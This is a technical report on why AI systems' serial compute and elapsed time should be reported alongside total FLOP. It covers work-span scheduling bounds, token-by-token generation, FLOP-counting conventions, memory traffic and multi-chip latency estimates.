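# Reporting serial compute separately from total compute in AI models

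## Total compute, serial compute and elapsed time

Total compute is the number of operations a computation performs. Serial compute is the number of operations in its longest chain where each operation needs the result of the one before. Modern AI chips carry out many thousands of operations at once, so a computation with a very large total can finish sooner than one with a much smaller total but a longer chain.

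AI researchers usually measure total compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication of two numbers. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, observe that the literature on how models improve with size still commonly reports computation as one FLOP figure, which treats a wide computation and a deep one as interchangeable. They illustrate the loss with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle many blanks do not depend on one another, and several people could fill them in at once. In a hard puzzle each blank waits on others. A stack of easy puzzles may cost as much computation in total as one hard puzzle, but extra helpers speed up only the stack. (It is a parable. Theorems about parallel computation concern how cost grows with the size of a problem, and a Sudoku grid has a fixed size.)

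### Work and span

The standard way to separate total compute from serial compute in computer science is to draw the computation as a graph, with a dot for each operation and an arrow from each operation to any other that needs its result. The arrows never form a loop, because no operation can depend on its own result. If each operation takes one unit of time, total compute, W, is the number of dots, and serial compute, D, is the number of dots on the longest path along the arrows, called the critical path. Textbooks call W the "work" and D the "span" or "depth". *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing* (Blumofe and Leiserson, 1999) uses this kind of graph to represent ordinary computer programs. Its example graph has 23 instructions, 10 of them on the longest path.

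Adding eight numbers takes seven additions in any order, so total compute W is 7. Someone who works from left to right needs the running total before each new addition, so serial compute D is also 7. Someone with helpers can add the numbers in pairs, doing four additions at once, then two, then one, which lowers D to 3 and leaves W at 7. Serial compute therefore depends on the procedure, and a cleverer procedure for the same task may have less of it.

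Even in parallel, summing n numbers takes at least log₂ n steps, because each addition combines only two values, so after k steps a result can depend on at most 2^k of the original numbers. Summing a million numbers takes 999,999 additions, with a critical path of 20 steps.

### How long p processors take

Suppose a machine has p processors that each perform one operation per unit of time, and let T be the time from start to finish. The machine completes at most p operations per unit of time, so T is at least W/p, where W is the total number of operations. It also has to perform the D operations on the critical path one at a time, so T is at least D.

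An upper limit requires an assumption about the schedule, because a machine can always waste time by leaving processors idle. The usual assumption is a "greedy" schedule: at every step the machine runs as many operations as it can out of those whose inputs are ready. Leiserson (2022), in *Scheduling Theory and Task-Parallel Algorithms I*, a lecture at MIT, gives a short proof that sorts the steps into two kinds. In a full step all p processors are busy. There can be at most W/p of these before the operations run out. In a partial step fewer than p operations are ready, and the machine runs all of them. Every longest remaining path starts with a ready operation, so a partial step shortens what is left of the critical path by one, and there can be at most D such steps. Together:

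max(W/p, D) ≤ T ≤ W/p + D

The upper bound is usually named after Richard Brent, although Blumofe and Leiserson also credit earlier work by Graham. Brent's *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974) proved a slightly sharper form, D + (W − D)/p, by a different method. The proof starts with the schedule that unlimited processors would follow, which takes D steps. If one of those steps contains s operations, p processors need s/p steps to complete it, rounded up. Rounding adds at most (p − 1)/p each time, and summing over the D steps gives the formula. When two processors add the eight numbers in pairs, the lower limit is 3.5, or four whole steps, and Brent's upper limit is five; the addition can be done in four.

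Since W/p + D is at most twice the larger of its two terms, a greedy schedule never takes more than twice as long as the best possible one. In this idealised model, W and D therefore come close to determining the running time for a given p. Their ratio, W/D, is the greatest speed-up possible with any number of processors. Leiserson's lecture has a small graph with W = 18 and D = 9, which no machine can run more than twice as fast as a single processor. Doubling the processors nearly halves the time when p is far below W/D, but makes almost no difference when p is far above it. Leiserson's rule of thumb is to aim for W/D to be ten times p, which keeps T within about 10 per cent of W/p.

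Brent states that the model ignores the time spent fetching data, storing results and passing them between processors. This is a large omission for AI chips, where moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic. Converting W and D into seconds therefore requires knowing the particular hardware installation.

Amdahl's law is older than Brent's paper and amounts to a special case of these bounds. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against machines with many processors. He estimated that 40 per cent of the instructions computers executed in production were data-management housekeeping, which looked sequential. A machine dedicated to one purpose might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third, and he concluded that parallel hardware could raise throughput by five to seven times at most. His paper contains no equations. The usual formula appears in Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating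 Amdahl's Law*: if a fixed share s of the work is serial and the rest divides perfectly among p processors, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

which can never exceed 1/s. With a serial share of 5 per cent, the ceiling is 20. In terms of the graph, this is a chain of sW operations together with (1 − s)W operations that need nothing from one another. D is then about sW, and Brent's sharper bound turns into sW + (1 − s)W/p, which is Amdahl's running time.

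Gustafson quoted the formula to attack the way people used it. At Sandia National Laboratories, three physics programs with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent ran on 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson's group reported 1,016 to 1,021. They had enlarged the problem along with the machine, as people with a bigger machine generally do, so the parallel part grew while the serial part stayed about the same size. This does not contradict the formula, which applies to a problem of fixed size. Gustafson argued that more processors can do more work in the same time, even where they cannot shorten the chain of serial steps. Similarly, a company that runs language models can use more chips to run more chains of text side by side, but each chain has as many steps as before.

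### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text in chunks called tokens. Common words and punctuation marks take one token each (Kiely, *LLM Inference Mechanics*), and rarer words take several. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers.

A forward pass is one run through the model's layers. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer combines the numbers for a token with those for the tokens before it (a step called attention) and then transforms the result. The pass produces a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one token. Almost all the arithmetic is multiplying by the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and adding up the products. Each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so the total is about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, leaving out some smaller operations.

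All the tokens in a user's prompt are available from the start, so the model can process them together. The calculation for the five-hundredth token in a given layer needs the previous layer's results for tokens 1 to 500, but not the model's final output for any of them. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) therefore count the whole prompt as adding the depth of a single forward pass to the critical path in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*. Training on existing text works the same way. According to an article in ACM Queue, this parallelism makes training such models affordable.

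When a model writes, each pass needs the token chosen in the previous one, so the passes have to run one after another. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online guide, describes the loop of running the model, picking a token, appending it to the text and running the model again. In practice, the software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache, so each pass has to process only the new token. The cache saves a lot of total compute but doesn't change the number of passes. Reading a 1,000-token prompt and writing a 1,000-token answer take about the same number of FLOP, but reading has a critical path of one pass and writing has one of about 1,000. Some techniques reduce the number of passes a little. Baseten's *Inference* describes speculation, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and then checks the guesses, so some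 passes yield more than one token.

Chain of thought is text that a model writes to itself while it works towards an answer. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and information moves through them only from earlier to later. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that in a transformer, information can return to the earlier layers only through the written text, when a result from the top layers becomes a token that enters the bottom layers in the next pass. A model that writes for longer therefore performs more steps in sequence, with no change to its layers. Some problems seem to require many sequential steps, since nobody knows a procedure for them with a short critical path.

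### Two systems with the same FLOP count

Suppose two systems use the same model, with 100 billion active parameters, to answer the same question. Active parameters are the ones the model uses to process a given token, which in some models are only part of the total. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, each token requires about 2 × 10^11 FLOP.

System A writes one chain of thought of 64,000 tokens. System B writes 64 independent chains of 1,000 tokens each and takes the most common answer. Both write 64,000 tokens in total, so both use about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the hardware produces 100 tokens per second for each chain, A takes 640 seconds. B runs its chains in parallel, so it takes 10 seconds plus the short time needed to count the votes.

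The bounds apply directly if one token counts as the unit of work. W is 64,000 for both systems, while D is 64,000 for A and 1,000 for B. Let p be the number of chains that the installation can advance at the same time, each at 100 tokens per second:

| Chains at a time (p) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 seconds | 640 seconds |
| 8 | 640 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 64 | 640 seconds | 10 seconds |
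| 1,000 | 640 seconds | 10 seconds |

When only one chain can run at a time, the two systems take the same amount of time. B's advantage grows as more chains can run at once, up to 64. No time in the right-hand column falls below 10 seconds, because the steps within each of B's chains must run in order. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) makes the same observation about methods that sample several full solutions in parallel, where the critical path is still one entire solution.

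Tokens are a convenient unit for D here, but each forward pass is itself a graph with a critical path that runs up through the layers. A's 64,000 consecutive passes are therefore a far longer sequence of single operations. Measuring D in operations hardly changes the comparison between A and B, because by Besta and colleagues' formula the depth of a pass grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

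A chain of 64,000 tokens is long but realistic. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a study of competitive programming, describes training at an average response length of about 100,000 tokens. Multiplying the number of tokens by a constant time per token is a fair approximation for long answers. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) measured a model with 8 billion parameters on a single graphics card and found that writing time grew roughly in line with the number of tokens written, and was usually longer than the time to read the prompt. The rate of 100 tokens per second is a round number. Real rates depend on communication delays between chips and on whichever is slower, memory or arithmetic, as the cost model in *Inference economics of language models* (2025) sets out.

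The equal FLOP counts need correcting because the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out the compute that attention uses to compare each new token with all the earlier ones, and A's text becomes much longer than any of B's. Besta and colleagues' formula for writing with a cache puts this compute at about 4 × layers × width × context length, where width is how many numbers represent a token inside the model and context length is how many tokens have come before. A conventional model with 80 layers and a width of 10,000 would have roughly 100 billion parameters. A's context averages 32,000 tokens over the run, so attention adds about 10^11 FLOP per token to the 2 × 10^11 given by the simple rule, and A's total rises to about 1.9 × 10^16. For B, with an average context of 500 tokens, the addition is below 1 per cent. The gap would be smaller for models whose attention uses less compute. With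 the correction, A uses about one and a half times B's compute and takes 64 times as long.

### Three questions behind one cost figure

Total compute is the natural starting point for estimating how much hardware a job occupies. Dividing the FLOP by the rate the chips actually achieve gives the chip time used, which affects the job's price and how many other users the installation can serve. A and B use similar amounts of chip time, as either a FLOP count or a token count will show.

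The same counts are badly misleading about how long someone must wait for an answer, since one figure can describe both a 640-second wait and a 10-second wait. In *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) criticize research on dividing compute among queries for largely ignoring waiting time and considering only token use. They consider this omission especially harmful for agents, which have to send a model many queries during one task.

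The longest possible chain of reasoning was 64,000 passes for A and 1,000 for B, and B's would still be 1,000 if the system ran a million chains. Elapsed time can't replace this figure, because it also depends on how fast the system writes tokens. On a faster installation that wrote 6,400 tokens per second in a single chain, A would finish in 10 seconds, the same time B takes at 100 tokens per second, although A's critical path is 64 times as long. The length of the critical path is only an upper limit on how much reasoning was done in sequence, since A may have spent most of its 64,000 tokens repeating itself or rechecking a sum it had already got right.

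## What a FLOP count includes and leaves out

The rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter per token comes from matrix multiplication. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2mnk FLOP. When a single token passes through a matrix of k × n parameters, m is 1, so the multiplication takes 2kn FLOP, or 2 FLOP per parameter.

### The formula for a transformer

*LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model that interprets electrocardiograms, sets out a fuller version. Let p be the number of parameters in the layers, L the number of layers, d the width and V the number of different tokens in the vocabulary. For a prompt of T tokens and an answer of n tokens:

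reading = 2pT + 4LdT² + 2dV

writing = 2pn + 4Ld(nT + n(n − 1)/2) + 2dVn

The first term in each line is the rule of thumb, the second counts attention, and the third counts the step that turns the top layer's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The formula leaves out normalisation and other operations that treat each number separately.

A standard transformer with L layers of width d has about 12Ld² parameters in those layers. Attention for one new token therefore takes as many FLOP as all the parameters once about 6d tokens come before it, or 60,000 tokens for a model of width 10,000. By the formula in the guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), attention takes twice as many FLOP as the parameters at 12d tokens, so the guide is too generous in calling attention a small correction for texts up to that length. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy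 Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, calculated attention's share of the total for three open models. It rose from about 2 per cent at 512 tokens to 12 per cent at 4,000, 35 per cent at 16,000 and over half at 32,000.

Even these shares depend on whether the count includes unused comparisons. A token in a language model attends only to earlier tokens, so nearly half of the T² comparisons in the reading formula are unused, while the writing formula includes only those that are used. Reading 1,000 tokens therefore appears to take twice as much attention compute as writing them. Leaving out the unused comparisons lowers attention's share at 32,000 tokens from just over half to a little over a third for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open model.

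Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, reports that the backward pass often takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. At that ratio, each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass, or 6 in total. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

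### Conventions that change the total

Researchers disagree about whether a multiplication followed by an addition is one operation or two (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models*). According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some measuring software counts one, while chip makers' specifications usually count two. Published tables don't always make the choice obvious. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) lists an image model with 86.6 million parameters that uses 17.63 billion FLOP to process an image of 197 tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens gives about 17.1 billion multiply-adds, so the table must count each multiply-add as one operation. This report counts it as two, which puts the same model at about 35 billion FLOP.

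Errors can be larger for mixture-of-experts models. Part of each layer in these models consists of many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. The rule of thumb gives 6 billion FLOP per token for the active parameters and 60 billion for the total. Only the first figure reflects the arithmetic the chips perform, although the system has to store all 30 billion parameters.

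It is easy to miscount the FLOPs of a mixture-of-experts model. Prucs and colleagues multiply the cost of one expert by the number of active experts, which is eight for this model. Their table lists a width of 6,144, and with that value their formula gives about 30 billion FLOP per token, five times the active-parameter figure. But 128 experts of that width in each of 48 layers would hold 232 billion parameters, and the model has only 30 billion. Presumably 6,144 is the combined width of the eight active experts, so the formula multiplies by eight a second time. The same check on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, gives a plausible 19 billion parameters. If these values went into the study's plots, the plots overstate the compute of the first model but not of gpt-oss-20b.

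Number precision affects speed but usually not the FLOP count. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, recommends counting every operation equally, whether it uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Many AI chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast, so one training run may take about twice as much chip time as another with the same FLOP count.

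The Forum also leaves out recomputation. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which raises the total from 6 to 8. The Forum excludes these extra operations on the grounds that they don't make the resulting model more capable. The chips still perform them, though, so an estimate based on how long the chips ran will include them.

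For agents, prompt caching can matter more than any of the factors above. Suppose an agent calls a model 20 times, sending the whole conversation each time, and the conversation grows by 1,000 tokens per call. Without a cache, the model processes 1,000 tokens in the first call, 2,000 in the second, and 210,000 in all 20 calls. If the provider caches the results from earlier calls, the model processes only 20,000. The total compute differs by a factor of about ten, but the critical path hardly changes, because the model reads each call's prompt in one pass either way.

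### Order, memory traffic and idle hardware

Under any counting rule, a FLOP count leaves out the order of operations. Dehghani and colleagues at Google made this point in 2021 as part of a broader complaint that researchers tended to report whichever efficiency measure suited them and assume that the others would give similar results.

In their best-known comparison, Dehghani and colleagues tested three families of language model on 64 of Google's TPU-V3 chips. Standard Transformers have separate parameters for each layer. Universal Transformers reuse one set of parameters at every layer, so they store few. Switch Transformers are mixture-of-experts models, with many parameters and little arithmetic per parameter. The ranking changed depending on whether quality was plotted against parameters, FLOP or throughput. When it was plotted against parameters, Universal Transformers looked efficient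 and Switch Transformers did worse than standard ones. When it was plotted against FLOP, Universal Transformers lost their advantage and Switch Transformers looked very good, as they also did on speed. This is strong evidence against using parameter counts but much weaker evidence against using FLOP, which corrected the parameter count in the right direction for both Universal and Switch Transformers.

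A second experiment in the same paper bears more directly on serial compute. It varied the depth and width of vision transformers, which classify images by cutting them into patches and treating each patch as a token:

| Model | Layers | Billion FLOP, as published | Milliseconds per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D48 | 48 | 4.43 | 0.64 | 61.8% |
| W3072 | 12 | 4.44 | 0.35 | 58.3% |
| W4096 | 12 | 7.80 | 0.68 | 63.3% |

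D48 and W3072 have almost the same FLOP count, but D48 took 1.8 times as long. D48 is better on a plot of accuracy against FLOP, but neither model is clearly better on a plot of accuracy against time. W4096 used 76 per cent more FLOP than D48 and took only slightly longer. Dehghani and colleagues attribute the wide models' greater speed per FLOP to their having fewer sequential operations. But D48 has four times as many layers as W3072 and took only 1.8 times as long, so the length of the critical path alone doesn't predict the time either.

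Matching two systems on FLOP can produce an unfair test. The Perceiver IO paper compared a model with 425 million parameters and 40 layers to a version of the language model BERT, shrunk to 20 million parameters and 6 layers so that the FLOP matched. The shrunken BERT would have run much faster, but readers could not tell this from the matched FLOP figures.

A FLOP count also leaves out memory traffic. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) counts this separately. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix requires reading both and writing the result, which moves mk + kn + mn numbers. For a matrix of 10,000 × 10,000 parameters, processing 1,000 input tokens together takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP and moves 1.2 × 10^8 numbers. Generating 1,000 tokens one at a time takes the same number of FLOP, but the chip has to load the matrix 1,000 times and moves about 10^11 numbers, over 800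 times as many. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the arithmetic units stand idle while they wait for this data. *MLSYSIM* (2026) used a mathematical model to estimate the effect for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, answering one request on one graphics card. In its model, raising the card's memory bandwidth by 10 per cent shortened the generation time by 8.8 per cent, while raising its peak FLOP/s by 10 per cent had no effect.

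Software can also leave hardware idle. *The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) examines frameworks such as PyTorch, which turn a model's code into a series of operations on the graphics card. The main processor takes a roughly fixed time to launch each operation, so if the operations are small, the card finishes each one and waits for the next.

In one experiment, BERT ran on a single GPU with random text, and each timing was averaged over 100 forward passes after 10 warm-up passes. A single sequence of 128 tokens took 13.6 milliseconds. Doubling the model's width, which roughly quadruples its FLOP, gave a time of 13.4 milliseconds. Processing four sequences at once also took 13.4 milliseconds. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it moves up the layers, needed 42 per cent fewer multiply-adds than BERT and trained a third faster, but it ran more slowly in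 use because the shortening steps were extra operations to launch. Nvidia's A100 GPU was slower than the older V100 on single examples, even though its peak speed is 2.75 times as high.

For models limited in this way, Fernandez and colleagues found that the number of layers was a reasonable guide to latency and FLOP a poor one. This favours a serial measure, but partly just because each layer adds launches, many of which better software can remove. Compiling the model in advance with ONNX Runtime let it process single examples about 71 per cent faster on average than in PyTorch. BERT is also tiny by current standards, and the larger operations in bigger models keep a GPU busier.

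The problem persists in larger models. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter model writing text for one user at a time. Nvidia's L4 card produced tokens at a substantially lower cost than the far more powerful H100, which achieved the smallest fraction of its peak memory bandwidth of any card tested. The two cards ran different software, so the hardware may not account for the whole difference in cost.

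### Accuracy plotted against FLOP

Reasoning models have made FLOP counts more useful in one respect, because two models of the same size can now write answers of very different lengths. Prucs and colleagues plotted accuracy against average estimated FLOP per question for 19 open models on five sets of questions, from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Each model answered each question once, with no limit on length except the longest text it could handle.

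The models at the upper left edge of such a plot form its Pareto frontier, where no other model both uses less compute and is more accurate. For someone with a fixed amount of chip time, the frontier narrows the choice to a few models. It also indicates the point beyond which more compute adds little accuracy. On the two easier mathematics sets, accuracy levelled off below about 10^16 FLOP per question, and on the harder sets it levelled off at a higher FLOP count. Some models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched models of 30 billion or more with less total compute by writing longer chains of thought.

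Individual points may be unreliable because the competition sets are small and one attempt per question leaves a lot to chance. On the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 50 per cent in the study, compared with an officially reported 76.3 per cent. A buyer choosing between models with neighbouring points should probably run both.

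Mixture-of-experts models led the frontier, which Prucs and colleagues explain by noting that these models use less compute per token and so can write much longer chains with the same total compute. The models that look most efficient on this plot may therefore also keep users waiting longest. Suppose that Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B reached the same accuracy at 3 × 10^14 FLOP per question. Gemma uses all its parameters for every token and could write about 5,200 tokens. Qwen, at 6 billion FLOP per token plus the study's own allowance for attention, could write about 27,000. The two would share one point on the plot, but Qwen would need about five times as many consecutive forward passes. The difference in time could be smaller, because Qwen might write each token faster.

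The average also does not show that nearly all the models used more compute on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. Many of the longest waits would therefore end in a wrong answer.

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Kinetics* that FLOP alone is the wrong measure even for comparing the total resources models use. They added the memory traffic for the cache of earlier tokens, converted into equivalent FLOP using the specifications of Nvidia's B200 chip. They then compared Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the 2024 AIME. When they counted only FLOP, each model size gave the best accuracy over a meaningful range of compute budgets. When they included memory traffic, the 14-billion-parameter model was more efficient than the 4- and 8-billion models, even at accuracies below 40 per cent. Small models have large caches relative to their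 size. At 32,000 tokens, the smallest model's cache takes up 3.5 gigabytes, compared with 1.2 gigabytes for the model itself, while the 32-billion model's cache takes up only 8 gigabytes.

This conflicts with the later study, in which small models did well. The right account for a given installation depends on whether arithmetic or memory limits it, and memory seems the more likely limit for long chains of thought. Choosing by the corrected frontier reduced the estimated resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three. The correction raises the estimate for long chains, but the resulting figure still combines total resource use with sequential length, so readers can't work out a chain's length from it.

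### The case for counting FLOP

A FLOP count calculated from a model's design is the same on any hardware or software, whereas a developer can improve measured times by renting better chips or rewriting the software, without changing the model. Two laboratories that use different machines can therefore compare their FLOP counts, provided they state their counting rules. Dehghani and colleagues credited FLOP with this advantage, although they warned against relying on any single measure.

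Outsiders can also estimate FLOP without access to the system. For training, Sevilla and colleagues give two methods:

FLOP ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes over the data

FLOP ≈ training time × chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The number of connections is roughly the number of parameters, and for a language model each token counts as one example. Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve, and the suggested value for large language models is 30 per cent. At that utilisation, the second method gives about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP for 10,000 chips running for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. If utilisation was actually 40 per cent, the total is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An error of that size seldom matters when comparing models whose training compute differs by factors of ten, or when judging whether a model is far above a legal threshold.

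Compute estimates are less reliable when a company keeps its model's size, data and hardware secret. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude models. He said most of those released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, some much less.

FLOP counts also track hardware use fairly well when the chips are busy and the models are similar. Dehghani and colleagues ran one vision transformer with four patch sizes, cutting the tokens per image from 785 to 17. The FLOP count fell by a factor of 84 and the time per image by a factor of 65, while the parameter count rose slightly. Fernandez and colleagues found a reasonably consistent time per FLOP for the well-optimised operations in BERT, but not for the unusual ones in models designed for phones.

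Where designs differ more, reporting both FLOP and measured time is a practical compromise. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) did this for models that predict the forces between atoms. Some of these models build in the symmetries of physical space and tend to use graphics cards less fully, so FLOP alone could understate how long they take to train. The study trained every model on identical hardware and fitted its results twice, once against FLOP and once against hours.

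## How elapsed time depends on hardware and serving choices

The same model can take a minute and a half or twenty minutes to write the same long text, depending on the chips, the software and how many other people are using them. A few hardware specifications are enough to estimate roughly how long each token takes.

### Time per token on one chip

Ege Erdil's *Inference economics of language models* starts with a single chip that holds the whole model and works on texts short enough for attention to be negligible. To write a token, the chip has to read every parameter from memory. It also has to do 2 FLOP of arithmetic per parameter for each request it is serving. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

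time per token = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

N is the number of parameters, p the number of bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, C the chip's FLOP/s, and b the batch size, or the number of requests the chip processes together.

Reading takes as long for one request as for a hundred, because the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. The arithmetic grows with the batch. The two times are equal when the batch size is

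b* = pC/2B

Extra requests slow nobody down until the number of requests reaches b*, after which each one slows everybody down without reducing the chip time per token. A provider with enough customers would therefore run at b*, at least in this simple version.

Consider a model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits (2 bytes) each, on Nvidia's H100. Erdil's figures for this chip are a bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes per second and 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. The parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so reading them takes about 42 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one request takes 0.14 milliseconds. The best batch size is about 300. A lone user would get 24 tokens per second, and so would each of 300 users sharing the chip, although throughput would rise from 24 to about 7,100 tokens per second. (The example is hypothetical, since an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory and could not hold the model.)

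### Several chips and the delay between them

An operator can split each parameter matrix across several chips, which is called tensor parallelism. Each chip then reads less and does less arithmetic, but it produces only part of each result, and the chips have to combine their parts before the next multiplication can start. A standard transformer layer has four matrix multiplications that must run in order, so it needs four of these exchanges.

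If R chips pass messages around a ring, an exchange takes 2(R − 1) hops from one chip to its neighbour. With a large number of chips, n, the most efficient split involves only about √n of them in any one exchange. For a model with L layers, k exchanges per layer and h seconds per hop, and a batch no larger than b*, this gives:

time per token = 2Lkh(√n − 1) + pN/(nB)

Adding chips increases the first term, which is communication, and decreases the second, which is reading. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the number of chips with the lowest latency, and substituting it back gives the latency itself:

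n* = (pN/(LkhB))^(2/3)

lowest time per token = 3(Lkh)^(2/3)(pN/B)^(1/3) − 2Lkh

These hold when n* comes out above 1. Otherwise one chip is fastest.

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers with four exchanges each, and a hop takes 1 microsecond. Lkh is then 320 microseconds, and n* is about 26:

| H100 chips | Communication (ms) | Reading (ms) | Time per token (ms) | Tokens per second for each user |
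|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 24 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 10.6 | 11.2 | 89 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 154 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 235 |
| 64 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 194 |
| 256 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 102 |

The best arrangement is ten times as fast as a single chip, and 256 chips are slower than eight. The speedup is limited because each pass contains 320 exchanges that must happen one after another. Some models, including Google's PaLM, run the attention part of a layer alongside the part that follows it in a standard transformer, which can cut the exchanges per layer from four to two. In the example, this would lower the minimum time from 4.3 to 2.8 milliseconds with almost no change in FLOP.

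For large models, the minimum time per token is proportional to the number of layers and to the two-thirds power of the width. Doubling the layers doubles both the FLOP and the minimum time, while doubling the width quadruples the FLOP but raises the minimum time by only about 60 per cent. Ranking the two resulting models by FLOP would therefore wrongly suggest that the wider one is slower, even though its minimum time per token is lower.

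Doubling memory bandwidth shortens the minimum time by only about a fifth, less than the single-chip case suggests. Groq's chips have up to 80 terabytes per second of bandwidth, 24 times as much as an H100, but in Erdil's comparison Groq's service was generally only two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips.

A latency figure also leaves out how much hardware was used. With the 26 chips, each user waits 4.3 milliseconds per token whether the batch is one user or a full 300. But each token uses 111 milliseconds of chip time with one user and about 0.37 milliseconds with 300, compared with 0.14 milliseconds on a single chip with the same batch of 300.

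### How well the estimate fits measured speeds

The simple version leaves out the limited bandwidth of the network between chips and the time it takes to start each exchange. According to Erdil, Nvidia's communication software takes about 6.8 microseconds to start each exchange, and launching each operation takes about 4 more. Over 320 exchanges, these fixed delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token, nearly as much as the whole minimum in the table. In practice, the matrices also have to divide evenly among the chips, whereas the simple version allows any number of chips.

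Even so, the simple version came reasonably close. In April 2024, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI services, measured the fastest provider on Nvidia chips at about 150 tokens per second for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and about 400 for the 8-billion version. The simple version puts the ceilings at 234 and 966, so the services reached 64 and 41 per cent of them. Fixed costs, if they are the main omission, would explain the larger gap for the smaller model, because it requires less reading between exchanges.

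If the number of layers grows with roughly the fourth root of the parameter count, the formula also implies a cruder rule that time per token should grow with the square root of the parameter count. Google's best times for PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds. Starting from the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two. Erdil warns against giving this agreement too much weight, since several of the neglected effects should make large models slower than the rule implies and presumably happen to cancel out.

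Erdil's fuller version adds the fixed delays, network bandwidth, attention and mixture-of-experts models. It also assumes that chips sustain only 75 per cent of their peak bandwidth and 70 per cent of their peak arithmetic. In this version, the leading provider's combination of speed and price for the 70-billion-parameter model looked impossible, even with 8-bit parameters, until Erdil assumed that the provider was using speculative decoding. That assumption is plausible, but better communication software could also explain the gap. Outsiders can't see which the provider had, so the match is weaker evidence for Erdil's model than if the provider had published its set-up.

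*LIMINAL* (2025) also models the time per token using memory bandwidth, arithmetic and synchronisation between chips. It leaves out delays from operating systems, drivers and other software, so calculations like these are best read as lower limits.

### Batch size, load and context length

In the simple version, latency stays flat until the batch size reaches b*. In practice it starts to rise earlier, because for every new token the chips must also reread each request's cache of earlier tokens, and requests can't share these caches as they share the parameters.

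This effect can be large in Mistral Large 2, an open model with 123 billion parameters. Its parameters take up 244 gigabytes, and each request's cache takes up 36 gigabytes after 100,000 tokens of text. On 16 H100s at peak bandwidth, reading the parameters and one cache would take 5.3 milliseconds. With 20 such requests in the batch, reading the parameters and all 20 caches would take 18.3 milliseconds, not counting communication between chips. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about a sixth of that size per token, so long texts slow it down far less.

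A further reason that mixture-of-experts models slow down is that tokens from different requests go to different experts, and the chips must read every expert that any of the tokens uses. *SiFAR* (2026), a paper on faster exchanges between chips, also makes this point. If each token uses one in every s experts, chosen at random, the chips read an expected share of 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b of the expert parameters for b requests. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token, so s is 16. The chips then read about 6 per cent of the expert parameters for one request, 64 per cent for 16 requests and 98 per cent for 64 requests. The FLOP per token are the same in all three cases.

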